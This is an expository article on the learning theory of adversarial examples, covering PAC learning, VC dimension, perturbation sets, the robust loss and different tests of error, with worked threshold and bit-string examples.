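# Adversarial examples in learning theory: perturbation sets, the perfect attack oracle and the robust loss

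## The learning problem when inputs are altered at test time

An adversarial example is an input that an adversary has altered, often too slightly for a person to notice, so that a trained classifier gives it the wrong label. Learning theorists model this by fixing in advance which alterations the adversary may make to each input. They ask when a learner can find a classifier that withstands all those alterations, and how many training examples that takes.

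Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues named adversarial examples in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They took photographs that AlexNet, an object-recognition neural network, labelled correctly, and searched for the smallest change to each photograph's pixels that would make the network output a label they had chosen. That label was "ostrich" in every AlexNet example they printed. Over 64 photographs, the change averaged 0.0065 on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1, which is less than two of the 255 steps in an ordinary digital image.

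Random noise does much less harm than deliberate changes. When the same researchers added so much random noise to handwritten digits that they were hardly readable, a classifier still got about half of them right. Deliberate changes roughly a sixteenth of that size reduced accuracy to zero. This gap is why the theory uses the worst permitted alteration rather than a typical one.

A year later, *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) proposed an explanation for adversarial examples and a fast method for constructing them. The method computes whether raising or lowering each pixel's value increases the network's training loss, then shifts every pixel by the same small amount in the direction that increases it. A shift the size of the smallest bit in an 8-bit image was enough to change the label that GoogLeNet, another image classifier, gave a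 photograph.

"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" starts its explanation with linear classifiers, which multiply each of n input values by a weight and add up the results. If the weights have average size a, shifting every value by ε in the direction of its weight's sign changes the total by ε·a·n. For images, this change grows with the number of pixels, even if each pixel shifts only slightly. A linear classifier that told 3s from 7s with a 1.6% error rate got 99% wrong after shifts of 0.25 per pixel, which are visible but leave the digits easy for a person to read. The learning theory does not depend on this explanation being right for deep networks.

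In 2004, before either paper, Nilesh Dalvi and colleagues studied spammers who got past linear filters by inserting innocuous words. But Hanneke and Shaeiri (2026), in *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates*, date the surge of interest in adversarial examples to these two papers on images, and most of the theory came after them.

### Clean training data, altered test inputs

The adversary acts only at test time. Montasser (2023), in *Theoretical Foundations of Adversarially Robust Learning*, stresses that the training sample consists of independent, untampered draws, and that robustness to a corrupted training set is a separate problem. In the spam case, a sender who rewords a message to get it past a trained filter is attacking at test time, whereas someone who plants mislabelled messages in the filter's training set is poisoning the data.

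When inputs are altered only at test time, the learner can trust that its training sample reflects the distribution that test inputs come from before the adversary alters them. But the sample contains no adversarial examples unless the learner generates some itself, so the raw data gives no information about what the adversary will do.

### Learning from a clean sample

Without an adversary, the formal model has a set X of possible inputs, two labels + and −, and a probability distribution D over pairs (x, y) of an input and its label. The learner does not know D. It receives a sample S of m pairs drawn independently from D and outputs a classifier, which can be any function from inputs to labels. The benchmark is a hypothesis class H, a fixed collection of classifiers.

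As a running example, suppose inputs x are spread uniformly over [0, 1], and the true label is + if x ≥ 0.5 and − otherwise. Let H be the class of threshold classifiers h_t, where h_t labels x as + if x ≥ t and − otherwise.

The 0-1 loss of a classifier on a pair (x, y) is 1 if the classifier mislabels x and 0 otherwise. The 0-1 risk is the expected 0-1 loss over D, which is the probability that the classifier mislabels a fresh input. The classifier h_t mislabels exactly the inputs between t and 0.5, so its 0-1 risk is |t − 0.5|.

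The learner cannot compute that number, but it can count mistakes on the sample. Empirical risk minimization (ERM) outputs a classifier from H that makes the fewest. Suppose the sample contains 0.12, 0.31 and 0.44 with label −, and 0.58 and 0.90 with label +. Every threshold above 0.44 and up to 0.58 makes no mistakes, so ERM may return any of them. The worst of these has 0-1 risk 0.08.

Probably approximately correct (PAC) learning, which Leslie Valiant introduced in 1984, turns this into a guarantee with two tolerances. The accuracy ε allows for small details of D that a finite sample misses, and the failure probability δ allows for a very unrepresentative sample. A class H is PAC learnable if there is a learner that has a sufficient sample size m for every ε and δ between 0 and 1. A sample size is sufficient if, for every distribution D on which some classifier in H has zero risk, the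 learner's output has 0-1 risk at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ. Thus m may depend on ε, δ and H but not on D. The sample complexity is the smallest sufficient m for the best learner.

If ERM returns a threshold with risk above ε, then the sample has no points in the interval of length ε just above 0.5, or none in the interval of length ε just below it. Each of these events has probability (1 − ε)^m, which is at most e^(−εm), so m = ln(2/δ)/ε examples suffice. For ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01, this is 106 examples.

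The definition above describes the realizable setting, in which some classifier in H is perfect. In the agnostic setting, H may contain no perfect classifier, and the learner has to come within ε of the lowest risk in H. If each label in the threshold example flips with probability 0.1, then h_t has 0-1 risk 0.1 + 0.8·|t − 0.5|. The lowest risk is 0.1, at t = 0.5, so an agnostic learner succeeds if its risk is at most 0.1 + ε.

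A proper learner must output a member of H, while an improper learner may output any function, though its error is still compared with that of the best member of H. Improper learners usually output a majority vote of members of H. For example, if H contains the classifiers that output + on one interval and − elsewhere, then a vote among the intervals [0, 0.3], [0.2, 0.7] and [0.6, 1] gives + on two separate stretches, from 0.2 to 0.3 and from 0.6 to 0.7, which no single interval can do. Thresholds don't show this, because the majority vote of three thresholds is the middle one. In classical learning, the choice between proper and improper learners has only a minor effect on the sample complexity, but with an adversary, some classes can be learned only improperly.

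### VC dimension and the classical guarantees

A hypothesis class shatters a set of inputs if, for every way of assigning + and − to them, some classifier in the class produces those labels. The VC dimension d, named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis, is the size of the largest set that the class shatters, or infinity if it shatters arbitrarily large sets.

Thresholds have d = 1 because they can give a single point either label, but no threshold gives + to the left of two points and − to the right one. Intervals have d = 2 because no interval gives +, −, + to three points in order. The number of parameters does not reliably indicate the VC dimension. For example, the classifiers that output the sign of sin(θx) have one parameter, θ, but infinite VC dimension.

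Sauer's lemma converts the dimension into a count. On any m inputs, a class of VC dimension d produces at most

C(m,0) + C(m,1) + … + C(m,d)

different patterns of labels, where C(m,i) is the number of ways to choose i things out of m. For m ≥ d ≥ 1 this sum is at most (e·m/d)^d. Thresholds produce m + 1 patterns on m distinct points, which is exactly the bound for d = 1. Intervals also meet their bound: on 20 points they produce 211 patterns, out of 1,048,576 conceivable ones.

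The number of patterns matters because ERM fails when it picks a classifier that has risk above ε but makes no mistakes on the sample. Any single classifier with risk above ε makes no mistakes on m examples with probability at most e^(−εm). If the class is finite, adding these probabilities shows that ln(|H|/δ)/ε examples are enough. If it is infinite, the proof instead sums over the distinct patterns on the sample and on a second, imaginary sample. Sauer's lemma bounds the number of these patterns by a polynomial in m, and e^(−εm) shrinks faster than any polynomial grows.

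*Majority-of-Three is Optimal* (Rawal and Zhivotovskiy, 2026) gives an explicit bound: the probability that some classifier in H has risk above ε and still fits N examples perfectly is at most 2·(13/ε)^(2d)·e^(−εN/4). For thresholds with ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01, this bound requires 1,314 examples, compared with 106 from the direct calculation. The number is larger because the bound covers every class of the same dimension and every distribution.

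In the agnostic setting, the main tool is uniform convergence. For one classifier fixed in advance, the error rate on a large sample is close to the true risk by the law of large numbers. But ERM picks its classifier after seeing the sample, so the sample error and true risk have to be close for all classifiers in H at once. As Montasser explains, a sample of order (d + log(1/δ))/ε² brings them within ε of each other for every classifier in H, with probability at least 1 − δ. The sample error of ERM's output is no higher than that of the best classifier in H, and each of these sample errors is within ε of the corresponding true risk, so the output's true risk exceeds the best by at most 2ε.

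If d is infinite, no learner, proper or improper, succeeds. For any m there is a shattered set of 2m points. If the distribution is uniform on this set and the labels are chosen at random, a sample of size m leaves at least half of the points unseen. The learner can only guess the labels of those points, so its expected risk is at least 1/4.

Together these facts give the classical theorem: a class is PAC learnable if and only if its VC dimension is finite, and ERM is then sufficient. The optimal sample complexity, up to constant factors, is

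- (d + log(1/δ))/ε in the realizable setting, and
- (d + log(1/δ))/ε² in the agnostic setting.

The realizable rate is faster because one mistake on the sample is enough to eliminate a classifier, while in the agnostic setting the learner must distinguish error rates that differ by only ε.

ERM attains the agnostic rate. In the realizable setting, its general bound has an extra factor of log(1/ε) on d, visible in the 13/ε above. For some classes, some ways of choosing among the classifiers that fit the sample do require this extra factor. Steve Hanneke removed it in *The Optimal Sample Complexity of PAC Learning* (2015) by taking a majority vote over many ERM classifiers, each trained on a carefully chosen part of the data.

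Three classifiers are enough. The learner splits the sample into three equal blocks, trains one classifier on each, and takes the majority vote. The vote is wrong only where at least two classifiers are wrong, and independently trained classifiers seldom share many errors. Aden-Ali, Høgsgaard and colleagues (2024) proved in *Majority-of-Three* that this method attains the optimal expected error, which a single ERM classifier provably cannot. Rawal and Zhivotovskiy proved the full high-probability bound. The constant in their bound is 10^7, so the result describes how the error shrinks as the sample grows but doesn't give a practical sample size.

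### The dual VC dimension

The dual VC dimension d* is what one gets when inputs and classifiers exchange roles. Write the class as a table with a row for each classifier and a column for each input:

| | x1 | x2 | x3 | x4 | x5 | x6 | x7 | x8 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| h1 | + | + | + | + | − | − | − | − |
| h2 | + | + | − | − | + | + | − | − |
| h3 | + | − | + | − | + | − | + | − |

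Shattering two inputs requires four rows, one for each pair of labels. This table has three, so d = 1. The dual dimension d* is the size of the largest set of classifiers for which every assignment of + and − appears in some column. All eight assignments to h1, h2 and h3 appear, so d* = 3.

Montasser gives Patrick Assouad's general bound, d* < 2^(d+1). For d = 1, the largest value this allows is d* = 3, which the table reaches. Larger tables of the same kind, with k classifiers and one input for each of the 2^k possible columns, have d* = k and d = log₂ k, rounded down. With 1,023 classifiers, d is 9 and d* is 1,023. These classes are rather artificial. Thresholds have d* = 1, and for linear classifiers and some neural networks the two dimensions are equal or polynomially related.

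When a learner replaces a vote among a great many classifiers with a vote among a few, the number needed to keep the outcome the same at every input grows with d*. The classical sample bounds do not involve d*.

### The adversary in the threshold example

The learner still trains on m clean, correctly labeled pairs with inputs drawn uniformly from [0, 1]. At test time, a pair (x, y) is drawn from the same distribution, but an adversary may replace x with any point of [0, 1] within distance 0.1, and the classifier must label the result. For example, an input at 0.55 has label +, and the adversary can move it anywhere from 0.45 to 0.65. The classifier h_0.5 has zero 0-1 risk, but it labels the points in that range below 0.5 as −.

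## Perturbation sets, and which label an altered input should have

In the threshold example, the adversary is limited to points within 0.1 of x, but the general theory allows any set of inputs. A perturbation map U assigns to each input x a perturbation set U(x), the set of inputs that the adversary may substitute for x at test time. In the example, U(0.55) is the interval from 0.45 to 0.65, and U(0.03) is the interval from 0 to 0.13.

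*VC Classes are Adversarially Robustly Learnable, but Only Improperly* (Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro, 2019) requires only that U(x) be non-empty for every x, because the adversary must have some input to give the classifier at test time. U(x) may be finite or infinite, and it need not contain x. U need not be symmetric either. If a spammer can add words to a message but not delete any, the longer message belongs to the perturbation set of the shorter one, but not the other way round.

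Hanneke and Shaeiri add a technical condition so that the probabilities in the theory are defined. For every measurable set A of inputs, meaning one to which D can assign a probability, the set of inputs x for which U(x) contains a point of A must also be measurable. When A is the set of inputs that a classifier labels −, this ensures that the event "the adversary can turn x into something labelled −" has a probability.

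### Common perturbation sets

If U(x) = {x}, the adversary cannot change the input, and robust learning is ordinary PAC learning. Since the theory allows this map, a guarantee that covers every map requires at least as many examples as ordinary PAC learning does.

For images, the usual perturbation set is an ℓ∞ ball, which contains every image z whose pixels each differ from those of x by at most some radius ρ. An ℓ2 ball instead limits the square root of the sum of the squared changes, so it allows much less total change at the same radius. In a 28-by-28-pixel image of a handwritten digit, an ℓ∞ ball of radius 0.25 lets the adversary change all 784 pixels by 0.25, which is an ℓ2 distance of 7. An ℓ2 ball of radius 0.25 lets the adversary change one pixel by 0.25 or all of them by about 0.009. For strings of bits, the counterpart is the Hamming ball, which contains every string that differs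 from x in at most r positions. Anyone who chooses a norm ball assumes that changes within it never alter the correct label and that attackers make no larger changes.

Another choice is the set of rotated and shifted copies of an image. Rotating a photograph by a few degrees can turn dark pixels light along the edges of objects, so the rotated copy usually lies outside a small ℓ∞ ball around the original. This choice assumes that position and orientation don't affect the label. Gourdeau (2023), in *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks*, notes that this is true of a cat but can fail for a six, which may become a nine when rotated.

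U(x) may also be a list of at most k alterations, such as the known ways of disguising a spam message. This assumes that the list is complete, but it lets anyone check whether a classifier withstands the adversary on a given example by running the classifier on each alteration. Early bounds on the sample size grew roughly in proportion to k, and later ones with log k. *Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity* (Montasser, 2026) removed k from the bound by using an improper learner.

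If attackers may either rotate an image or change its pixel values, the designer can take the union of the two perturbation sets. A classifier that withstands the union withstands each kind of attack. But the union does not contain images that an attacker rotates and then changes pixel by pixel, so using it assumes that attackers use one technique at a time.

*Adversarially Robust Learning with Unknown Perturbation Sets* (Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro, 2021) mentions a more abstract set, the images that a person cannot tell apart from x. This is close to what most people mean by adversarial examples, and it assumes only that human judgement determines the right label. Nobody has a formula for this set, which is one reason to study learners that are not given U.

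At the far extreme, U(x) is the whole input space for every x. The input that the classifier receives then carries no information about x. A classifier that uses both labels fails on every example, because the adversary can always find an input to which it gives the wrong one. A constant classifier fails only on the examples with the other label. The best anyone can do is always to output the more common label, which in the threshold example means an error rate of 0.5. (This case is still useful as an example in the theory of learnability, because it leaves so little to learn.)

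### Attacks outside the norm ball

Real attackers do not stay inside norm balls, which is an obvious objection to much of the work on robustness. Montasser and colleagues concede in their 2021 paper that the sets of real interest are those of natural or imperceptible changes. Researchers often use simpler sets, partly because their training methods need U in explicit form. A norm ball leaves out a rotated image of a cat, and if its radius is large it includes images whose correct label has changed. Hanneke and Shaeiri list adversarial prompts and jailbreaks (prompts written to get past a language model's safeguards) among the newer forms of attack. It is unclear what the ball should be for text, because a change of wording, unlike a change of pixel value, has no natural size.

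The main sample bounds don't use the geometry of the perturbation sets. Those of Hanneke and Shaeiri and of Montasser in 2026 hold for every perturbation map. In Hanneke and Shaeiri's proof, a classifier that fails on x must mislabel at least one z in U(x). The proof picks one such z for each failure and then only counts the ways in which members of H can label the chosen points, so it never uses the distance from x to z.

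This partly answers the objection. The theorems still hold when someone replaces a norm ball with a better set, but each guarantee covers only the set that the designer chose, and a classifier that withstands small pixel changes may fail on rotations. The learner also needs a way to check whether a classifier withstands U on a training example, which is hard if U has no formula. Some results, including those on bit strings below, do depend on distance.

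### Three tests of error at an altered input

The perturbation map U determines which inputs the classifier may receive, but not what it should output on them. Most of the theory gives each altered input the label y of the original input x. The robust loss of h on (x, y) is 1 if h(z) ≠ y for at least one z in U(x), and 0 otherwise. This definition assumes that every input in U(x) has the same correct label as x.

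Gourdeau compares two standard image collections. In CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of objects, classes such as boats and dogs are well separated, and a small change will not turn one into the other. In MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, a few extra strokes can turn a three into an eight, and some images could be either a one or a seven.

The threshold example violates the assumption near 0.5. The adversary can move both 0.55, which has label +, and 0.42, which has label −, to 0.47. Under the robust loss, the correct label at 0.47 is + in the first case and − in the second, so every classifier is wrong in at least one of them. Similarly, for any x between 0.3 and 0.5, the inputs x and x + 0.2 have opposite labels and the adversary can move both to x + 0.1, so every classifier fails on at least one of them. Every classifier, including the true labelling, therefore has a robust risk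 (the expected robust loss) of at least 0.2.

There are other ways to decide what counts as an error. Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, sorted the definitions in the literature by what they compare h(z) with. Let c be the true labelling function, defined on every input, so that y = c(x). Then z in U(x) counts as an error

- under the corrupted-instance test if h(z) ≠ c(x),
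- under the error-region test if h(z) ≠ c(z), and
- under the prediction-change test if h(z) ≠ h(x).

In the corrupted-instance test, z is treated as a damaged copy of x, so its correct label is the label of x. The robust loss uses this test. Gourdeau calls it "constant in the ball", because h must output the same label y throughout U(x). She calls the error-region test "exact in the ball", because h must agree with c throughout U(x). The prediction-change test does not use the true labels.

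Under each test, a classifier's score is the probability that U(x) contains at least one error. For three classifiers in the threshold example, the scores are:

| Classifier | 0-1 risk | Corrupted instance | Error region | Prediction change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Threshold 0.5 (the truth) | 0 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Threshold 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.2 |
| Always + | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0 |

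An allowed perturbation can change the output of the threshold at 0.5 for every x from 0.4 to 0.6, so the threshold scores 0.2 under both the corrupted-instance and prediction-change tests. Its error-region score is 0 because it is never wrong.

The classifier with its threshold at 0.45 is wrong between 0.45 and 0.5. The adversary can reach that interval from any x between 0.35 and 0.6, so the error-region score is 0.25. Under the corrupted-instance test, the adversary succeeds on inputs with label − from 0.35 to 0.5, by moving them to 0.45 or above, and on inputs with label + from 0.5 to 0.55, by moving them below 0.45. These intervals have lengths 0.15 and 0.05, so the score is 0.2, the same as for the true threshold.

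The constant classifier never changes its output, so it has a perfect prediction-change score while getting half of all unaltered inputs wrong.

The corrupted-instance and error-region tests can give different results for x only if U(x) contains a point whose true label differs from that of x. Their scores therefore differ by at most the probability of drawing such an x, which is 0.2 here. The corrupted-instance and prediction-change tests can give different results only if h mislabels x, so their scores differ by at most the 0-1 risk. Diochnos and colleagues call the condition c(z) = c(x) for all nearby z "truth proximity". If it holds and h is right on all unaltered inputs, all three tests give the same results.

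For instance, suppose D is uniform on [0, 1] with the interval from 0.4 to 0.6 removed. The adversary can no longer move an input across 0.5, so the true threshold scores 0 on all three tests. The threshold at 0.45 now fails only on inputs from 0.35 to 0.4, so it scores 0.05/0.8 = 0.0625 on each test.

Gourdeau also describes a stricter definition from Suggala and colleagues (2019), in which an alteration is adversarial only if it makes the classifier wrong without changing the true label. In the original example, this definition gives 0 for the true threshold and 0.15 for the threshold at 0.45. Like the error-region test, it requires the true label of z.

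### Random bit strings

Diochnos and colleagues showed how much the choice of test matters for a standard learning problem. The inputs are uniformly random strings of n bits, and the adversary flips bits. The true labelling is a monotone conjunction, which outputs + exactly when every bit in some fixed list is 1. The classifier is a monotone conjunction too. They measured its robustness as the average number of flips that the adversary needs to produce an error. If the classifier's list has |h| bits and the true list has |c| bits, this number is

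- |h|/2 + 2^(−|h|) under the prediction-change test,
- between |h|/4 and |h| + 1/2 under the corrupted-instance test, and
- between min(|h|, |c|)/16 and min(|h|, |c|) + 1 under the error-region test, or infinite if h = c.

They then ran a well-known algorithm, FIND-S, on strings of 100 bits. FIND-S starts with all 100 bits in its list. For each example labelled +, it deletes the bits that are 0 in that example, since the true list cannot contain them. Each run used 7,232 examples, which is enough to guarantee a 0-1 risk of at most 1% with probability 95%. They averaged the results over 500 runs for each length of the true list.

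If the true list has 20 bits, only one string in 1,048,576 has label +. The training sample almost never contains such a string, so FIND-S deletes nothing and returns the list of all 100 bits. The resulting classifier outputs − on practically every string and is nearly always right.

Under the corrupted-instance and prediction-change tests, the adversary needs about 50 flips against this classifier, because it must turn every 0 into a 1 to get a +, and a random string has about 50 zeros. Under the error-region test, about 10 flips are enough, because a random string has about 10 zeros among the 20 bits that matter. Once the adversary has turned those into ones, the right answer is +, but the classifier still outputs −. The classifier looks robust under the other two tests because it hardly responds to its input, much like the constant classifier in the table. The three tests gave much closer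 results for a second algorithm, which kept its lists to at most 8 bits.

Diochnos and colleagues also proved limits on error-region robustness that hold for every classifier and every true labelling of uniformly random bit strings. If the classifier starts with a 0-1 risk of 1%, the following numbers of flips are enough:

| Adversary's goal | Flips, in the limit of large n | Flips, for every n |
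| --- | --- | --- |
| Raise the error to 50% | 1.17√n | 1.52√n |
| Raise the error to 99% | 2.34√n | 3.04√n |
| Produce an error on every input (average flips) | 1.17√n | 1.53√n |

For strings of 10,000 bits, the limiting figure for an error of 50% is 117 flips, or about 1.2% of the bits.

The proof uses the error region, which is the set of strings on which h and c differ. The adversary succeeds on x if some string in this region is within r flips of x. The proof therefore needs a lower bound on how many strings lie within r flips of a set containing 1% of all strings. An isoperimetric inequality shows that this number is smallest when the set is a Hamming ball. (Similarly, a sphere has the smallest surface area for its volume in ordinary space.) One such ball consists of the strings with the fewest ones. The number of ones in a random string is approximately normal with mean n/2 and standard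 deviation √n/2, so the edge of this ball is about 2.33 standard deviations, or just under 1.17√n, below the mean. Adding all strings within 1.17√n flips extends the ball to the mean, so it then contains half of all strings. Any other error region of the same size, expanded by the same number of flips, contains at least as many.

The argument needs some initial error, because if h agrees with c on every string, the error region is empty and the adversary can do nothing. The argument also shows only that a misclassified string exists nearby, which a real attacker may struggle to find. Diochnos and colleagues point out that such bounds apply to particular distributions, and that no bound known at the time covered the distributions that produce images.

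### When a learner can pass the error-region test

Under the error-region test, a learner has to predict the true labels of altered inputs, including ones that D never produces. Gourdeau proved that this is impossible in general, even if the adversary flips only one bit.

Her simplest example has two candidate labellings of bit strings: c1 outputs the first bit and c2 outputs the second. Under the distribution D, the first two bits are always equal and the rest are random, so the sample looks the same whichever candidate is correct. But if the adversary flips the first bit of any input, c1 and c2 disagree on the altered input, and any label the classifier gives it is wrong under one of them. The classifier's error-region scores against c1 and c2 therefore add up to at least 1, so one of them is at least 1/2, no matter how many examples the learner sees. The problem is trivial for an ordinary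 PAC learner, since both candidates have zero 0-1 risk.

The general theorem is that a class of functions on bit strings is efficiently learnable for every distribution under this test only if it is trivial, meaning it has at most two functions, which differ on every input. For any other class, efficient learning requires restricting the distribution or giving the learner extra information.

For some classes, restricting the distribution helps only against weak adversaries. *On the Hardness of Robust Classification* (2019), by Gourdeau, Kanade, Kwiatkowska and Worrell, considers monotone conjunctions under the uniform distribution. If the number of bits the adversary may flip grows faster than log n, no learner succeeds with a number of examples polynomial in n. Gourdeau's thesis strengthens this by showing that, against an adversary who flips ρ bits, a learner needs at least 2^(κρ) examples,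 for any constant κ < 2 and large enough ρ.

The proof uses two conjunctions with separate lists of 2ρ bits each. For ρ = 10, each list has 20 bits, so again about one string in a million has label +. Under either conjunction, all examples in a sample of 2^17 = 131,072 have label − with probability at least 1/2, and the learner then cannot tell which conjunction is the true one. With probability a little over 1/2, a random string has at least 10 ones among the 20 bits of a given list, so the adversary can change the remaining zeros to ones with at most 10 flips. The conjunction on that list then outputs +, while the other almost always still outputs −. Whatever the learner returns, its expected error-region score, over the sample and a random choice between the two conjunctions, is at least 5/48.

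Monotone conjunctions are learnable from polynomially many examples against an adversary who flips on the order of log n bits. This holds under the uniform distribution and, more generally, under any log-Lipschitz distribution, meaning one where flipping a bit changes a string's probability by at most a constant factor. The learner is again FIND-S. If the true list is short, examples with label + are common enough for FIND-S to recover it exactly. If the list is long, the adversary can almost never turn all of the list's zeros into ones, so − is the right answer at nearly every input within reach. Gourdeau proved the same log n threshold for decision lists, which are chains of if-then rules. Parity functions output whether the number of ones in a chosen set of positions is odd. Under log-Lipschitz distributions, a learner can recover the true parity function exactly and so withstands any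 number of flips.

Letting the learner ask for the true labels of individual points near its training inputs does not remove the exponential dependence on ρ. The learner gains much more from asking whether its classifier agrees with the truth everywhere within a given distance of a training input, and receiving a counterexample if it does not. Many classes become learnable for every distribution when that distance equals the adversary's budget, but if it is any smaller, learning for every distribution is again impossible for a wide range of classes. Gourdeau notes that the version where the distance equals the budget is the error-region counterpart of the perfect attack oracle.

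### Why most of the theory uses the original label

The corrupted-instance test is easier to apply than the error-region test because it needs only h, U(x) and the pair (x, y), while the error-region test needs c(z) at points that nobody has labelled. The corrupted-instance test also makes sense when there is no true labelling function, for example when the same input sometimes comes with label + and sometimes with label −. The agnostic setting requires a test that can handle such cases.

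Defining the label of every member of U(x) to be y also makes much more learnable. One labelled example then gives the correct label for all of U(x), and the learner can add altered copies of x to its training data with that label. Montasser and colleagues proved in 2019 that every class of finite VC dimension is learnable in this sense, for every perturbation map and every distribution. Gourdeau's example with the first and second bits shows that the corresponding statement for the error-region test is false. A theory for arbitrary distributions could therefore prove little using the error-region test, although Diochnos and colleagues recommend it as the default because it is arguably closer to what "wrong" ordinarily means.

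The drawback of the corrupted-instance test is that a bad classifier can score better than the true function. Suppose the true function is a monotone conjunction of k bits, the inputs are uniformly random strings, and the adversary may flip one bit. The adversary can change the function's output if all k bits are 1 or exactly one of them is 0, which has probability (k + 1)/2^k. For k = 3, the true function therefore fails with probability 0.5, while the classifier that always outputs − fails only when the true label is +, which has probability 0.125. If the true function is instead the parity of a chosen set of bits, flipping any one of them changes the label, so the true function fails on every input, while a constant classifier fails on half of them. As the perturbation sets grow towards the whole input space, the best classifier under this test becomes a constant.

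Some reported conflicts between accuracy and robustness depend on this definition. Diochnos and colleagues give the example of a 2018 proof by Tsipras and colleagues that the two can be at odds. That proof uses the corrupted-instance test. Under the error-region test, a classifier that is right everywhere is automatically robust.

*On the (Un-)Avoidability of Adversarial Examples* (2021) gives more examples where the best classifier for the robust loss differs drastically from the best one for the 0-1 loss. It proposes keeping the original label but adapting the size of the perturbation set to the margin, which is roughly how far the data around x lie from data with the other label. In the threshold example, one could let the adversary move x by up to half its distance from 0.5 or up to 0.1, whichever is smaller. The adversary could then never move an input across 0.5, so the true threshold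 would have zero robust risk. Because the learner does not know where the true boundary is, the paper also gives a version of the loss that can be computed from the sample, and a corresponding way of adding altered points to the training data.

Using the original label does no harm when the distribution is robustly realizable, meaning that some classifier in H has zero robust risk. With probability 1, that classifier gives every member of U(x) the label y, so one can treat it as the true labelling, and truth proximity then holds. In the agnostic setting, where H may contain no such classifier, the original label can do harm. If U is so large that a constant classifier is the best in H, a learner may come within ε of the lowest robust risk by returning something close to a constant.

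## How the robust loss differs from the 0-1 loss

In symbols, the robust loss of a classifier h on a labelled example (x, y) is

sup over z in U(x) of 1[h(z) ≠ y].

The indicator 1[h(z) ≠ y] is 1 if h gives z a label other than y and 0 otherwise, and the supremum ("sup") is its largest value over all z in U(x). The robust risk is the average of the robust loss over the distribution D, and the empirical robust risk is its average over the training sample.

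Robust empirical risk minimization (RERM) outputs a classifier from H with the lowest empirical robust risk. In the earlier sample of five points, 0.12, 0.31 and 0.44 have label −, and 0.58 and 0.90 have label +. If the adversary can move each point by up to 0.1, a threshold above 0.48 and up to 0.54 fails on both 0.44 and 0.58, because the adversary can move either point across it. Thresholds above 0.41 and up to 0.48 fail only on 0.44, and thresholds above 0.54 and up to 0.80 fail only on 0.58. Every threshold fails on at least one example, so RERM may return any threshold in the last two ranges. On this small sample, it cannot return the true threshold, 0.5, because that threshold fails on two examples.

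Hanneke and Shaeiri describe RERM as the formalization of adversarial training, which they consider the most successful defence in practice. Adversarial training alternates between two steps. An attack algorithm alters each training example within its perturbation set to raise the network's loss, and the training algorithm then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the altered examples. This only approximates RERM, because the attack may miss the worst alteration and the training algorithm may not find the best weights.

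### The loss depends on a whole set of inputs

The 0-1 loss on (x, y) depends only on h(x), while the robust loss depends on the labels that h gives throughout U(x). The 0-1 losses on (x, +) and (x, −) always add up to 1, because h is wrong on exactly one of them. The robust losses on these two examples add up to 2 if h uses both labels within U(x). The robust loss of such an h therefore cannot be written as 1[g(x) ≠ y] for any function g that takes only the values + and −.

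*Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport* (Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal, 2019) replaces h with a "degraded" classifier that has a third output, ⊥, which always counts as an error. The degraded classifier outputs a label at x if h gives that label to all of U(x), and ⊥ otherwise. For the threshold at 0.5, it outputs − below 0.4, ⊥ from 0.4 up to 0.6, and + from 0.6 upwards.

Treating this as ordinary learning with a changed class can fail, because a learner for three-valued functions may return one that no classifier produces. For example, the function that outputs − below 0.5 and + from 0.5 upwards makes no errors. But the adversary can move both 0.45 and 0.55 to 0.5, so h would have to give 0.5 both labels to produce this function. Montasser and colleagues note that robust learning is a special case of Vapnik's "general learning", but that it cannot, in general, be rewritten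 as supervised learning with a modified class or loss.

Counting ordinary errors on training data with altered copies added does not give the robust loss either. Suppose there are ten examples with ten alterations each. One classifier fails on all ten alterations of a single example, and another fails on one alteration of every example. Both make 10 errors on the 100 copies, but the first has an empirical robust risk of 0.1 and the second has a risk of 1. Both measures are zero when a classifier makes no errors on any copy.

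### Ordinary errors and boundary errors

If x belongs to U(x), the adversary may leave x unchanged, so the robust loss is at least the 0-1 loss. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (2019) points this out for balls around x, and adds that the two risks are equal when the radius is zero. The robust loss can be smaller than the 0-1 loss when U(x) excludes x. Suppose the adversary in the threshold example must add 0.1 to every input, with results capped at 1. The threshold at 0.6 then has zero robust risk, although it mislabels a tenth of unaltered inputs.

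When x does belong to U(x), the robust risk splits exactly into two parts:

robust risk = 0-1 risk + boundary error.

The boundary error, as *Robust optimization for adversarial learning with finite sample complexity guarantees* (2024) defines it, is the probability that h labels x correctly but the adversary can push x across the decision boundary. In the threshold example, with the original adversary, the parts are:

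| Threshold | 0-1 risk | Boundary error | Robust risk |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.2 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.3 |

The boundary error depends on the true labels, which makes it awkward to bound. In *Nonparametric Classification under Adversarial Attacks*, Zhang, Peng and Yang (2026) replace it with the prediction-change score from the previous section, the probability that h assigns both labels within U(x). This score depends only on where the inputs lie and where h's boundary is. They add it to the excess 0-1 risk, which is the 0-1 risk of h minus the lowest 0-1 risk any classifier can have. They prove that the robust risk exceeds that lowest risk by at least half of this sum and at most all of it. For the threshold at 0.45, the sum is 0.05 + 0.2 = 0.25, so the robust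 risk is between 0.125 and 0.25.

### The best classifier can change

For a threshold t between 0.4 and 0.6, the adversary succeeds on inputs with label − from t − 0.1 to 0.5 and on inputs with label + from 0.5 to t + 0.1. The robust risk is therefore

(0.6 − t) + (t − 0.4) = 0.2,

whatever t is. Further out it is |t − 0.5| + 0.1, until it levels off at 0.5 for thresholds below 0.1 or above 0.9. The 0-1 risk has a single lowest point, at t = 0.5, but the robust risk is flat from 0.4 to 0.6. A learner that looks only at the robust risk has no reason to prefer the true threshold to 0.6, which mislabels one unaltered input in ten.

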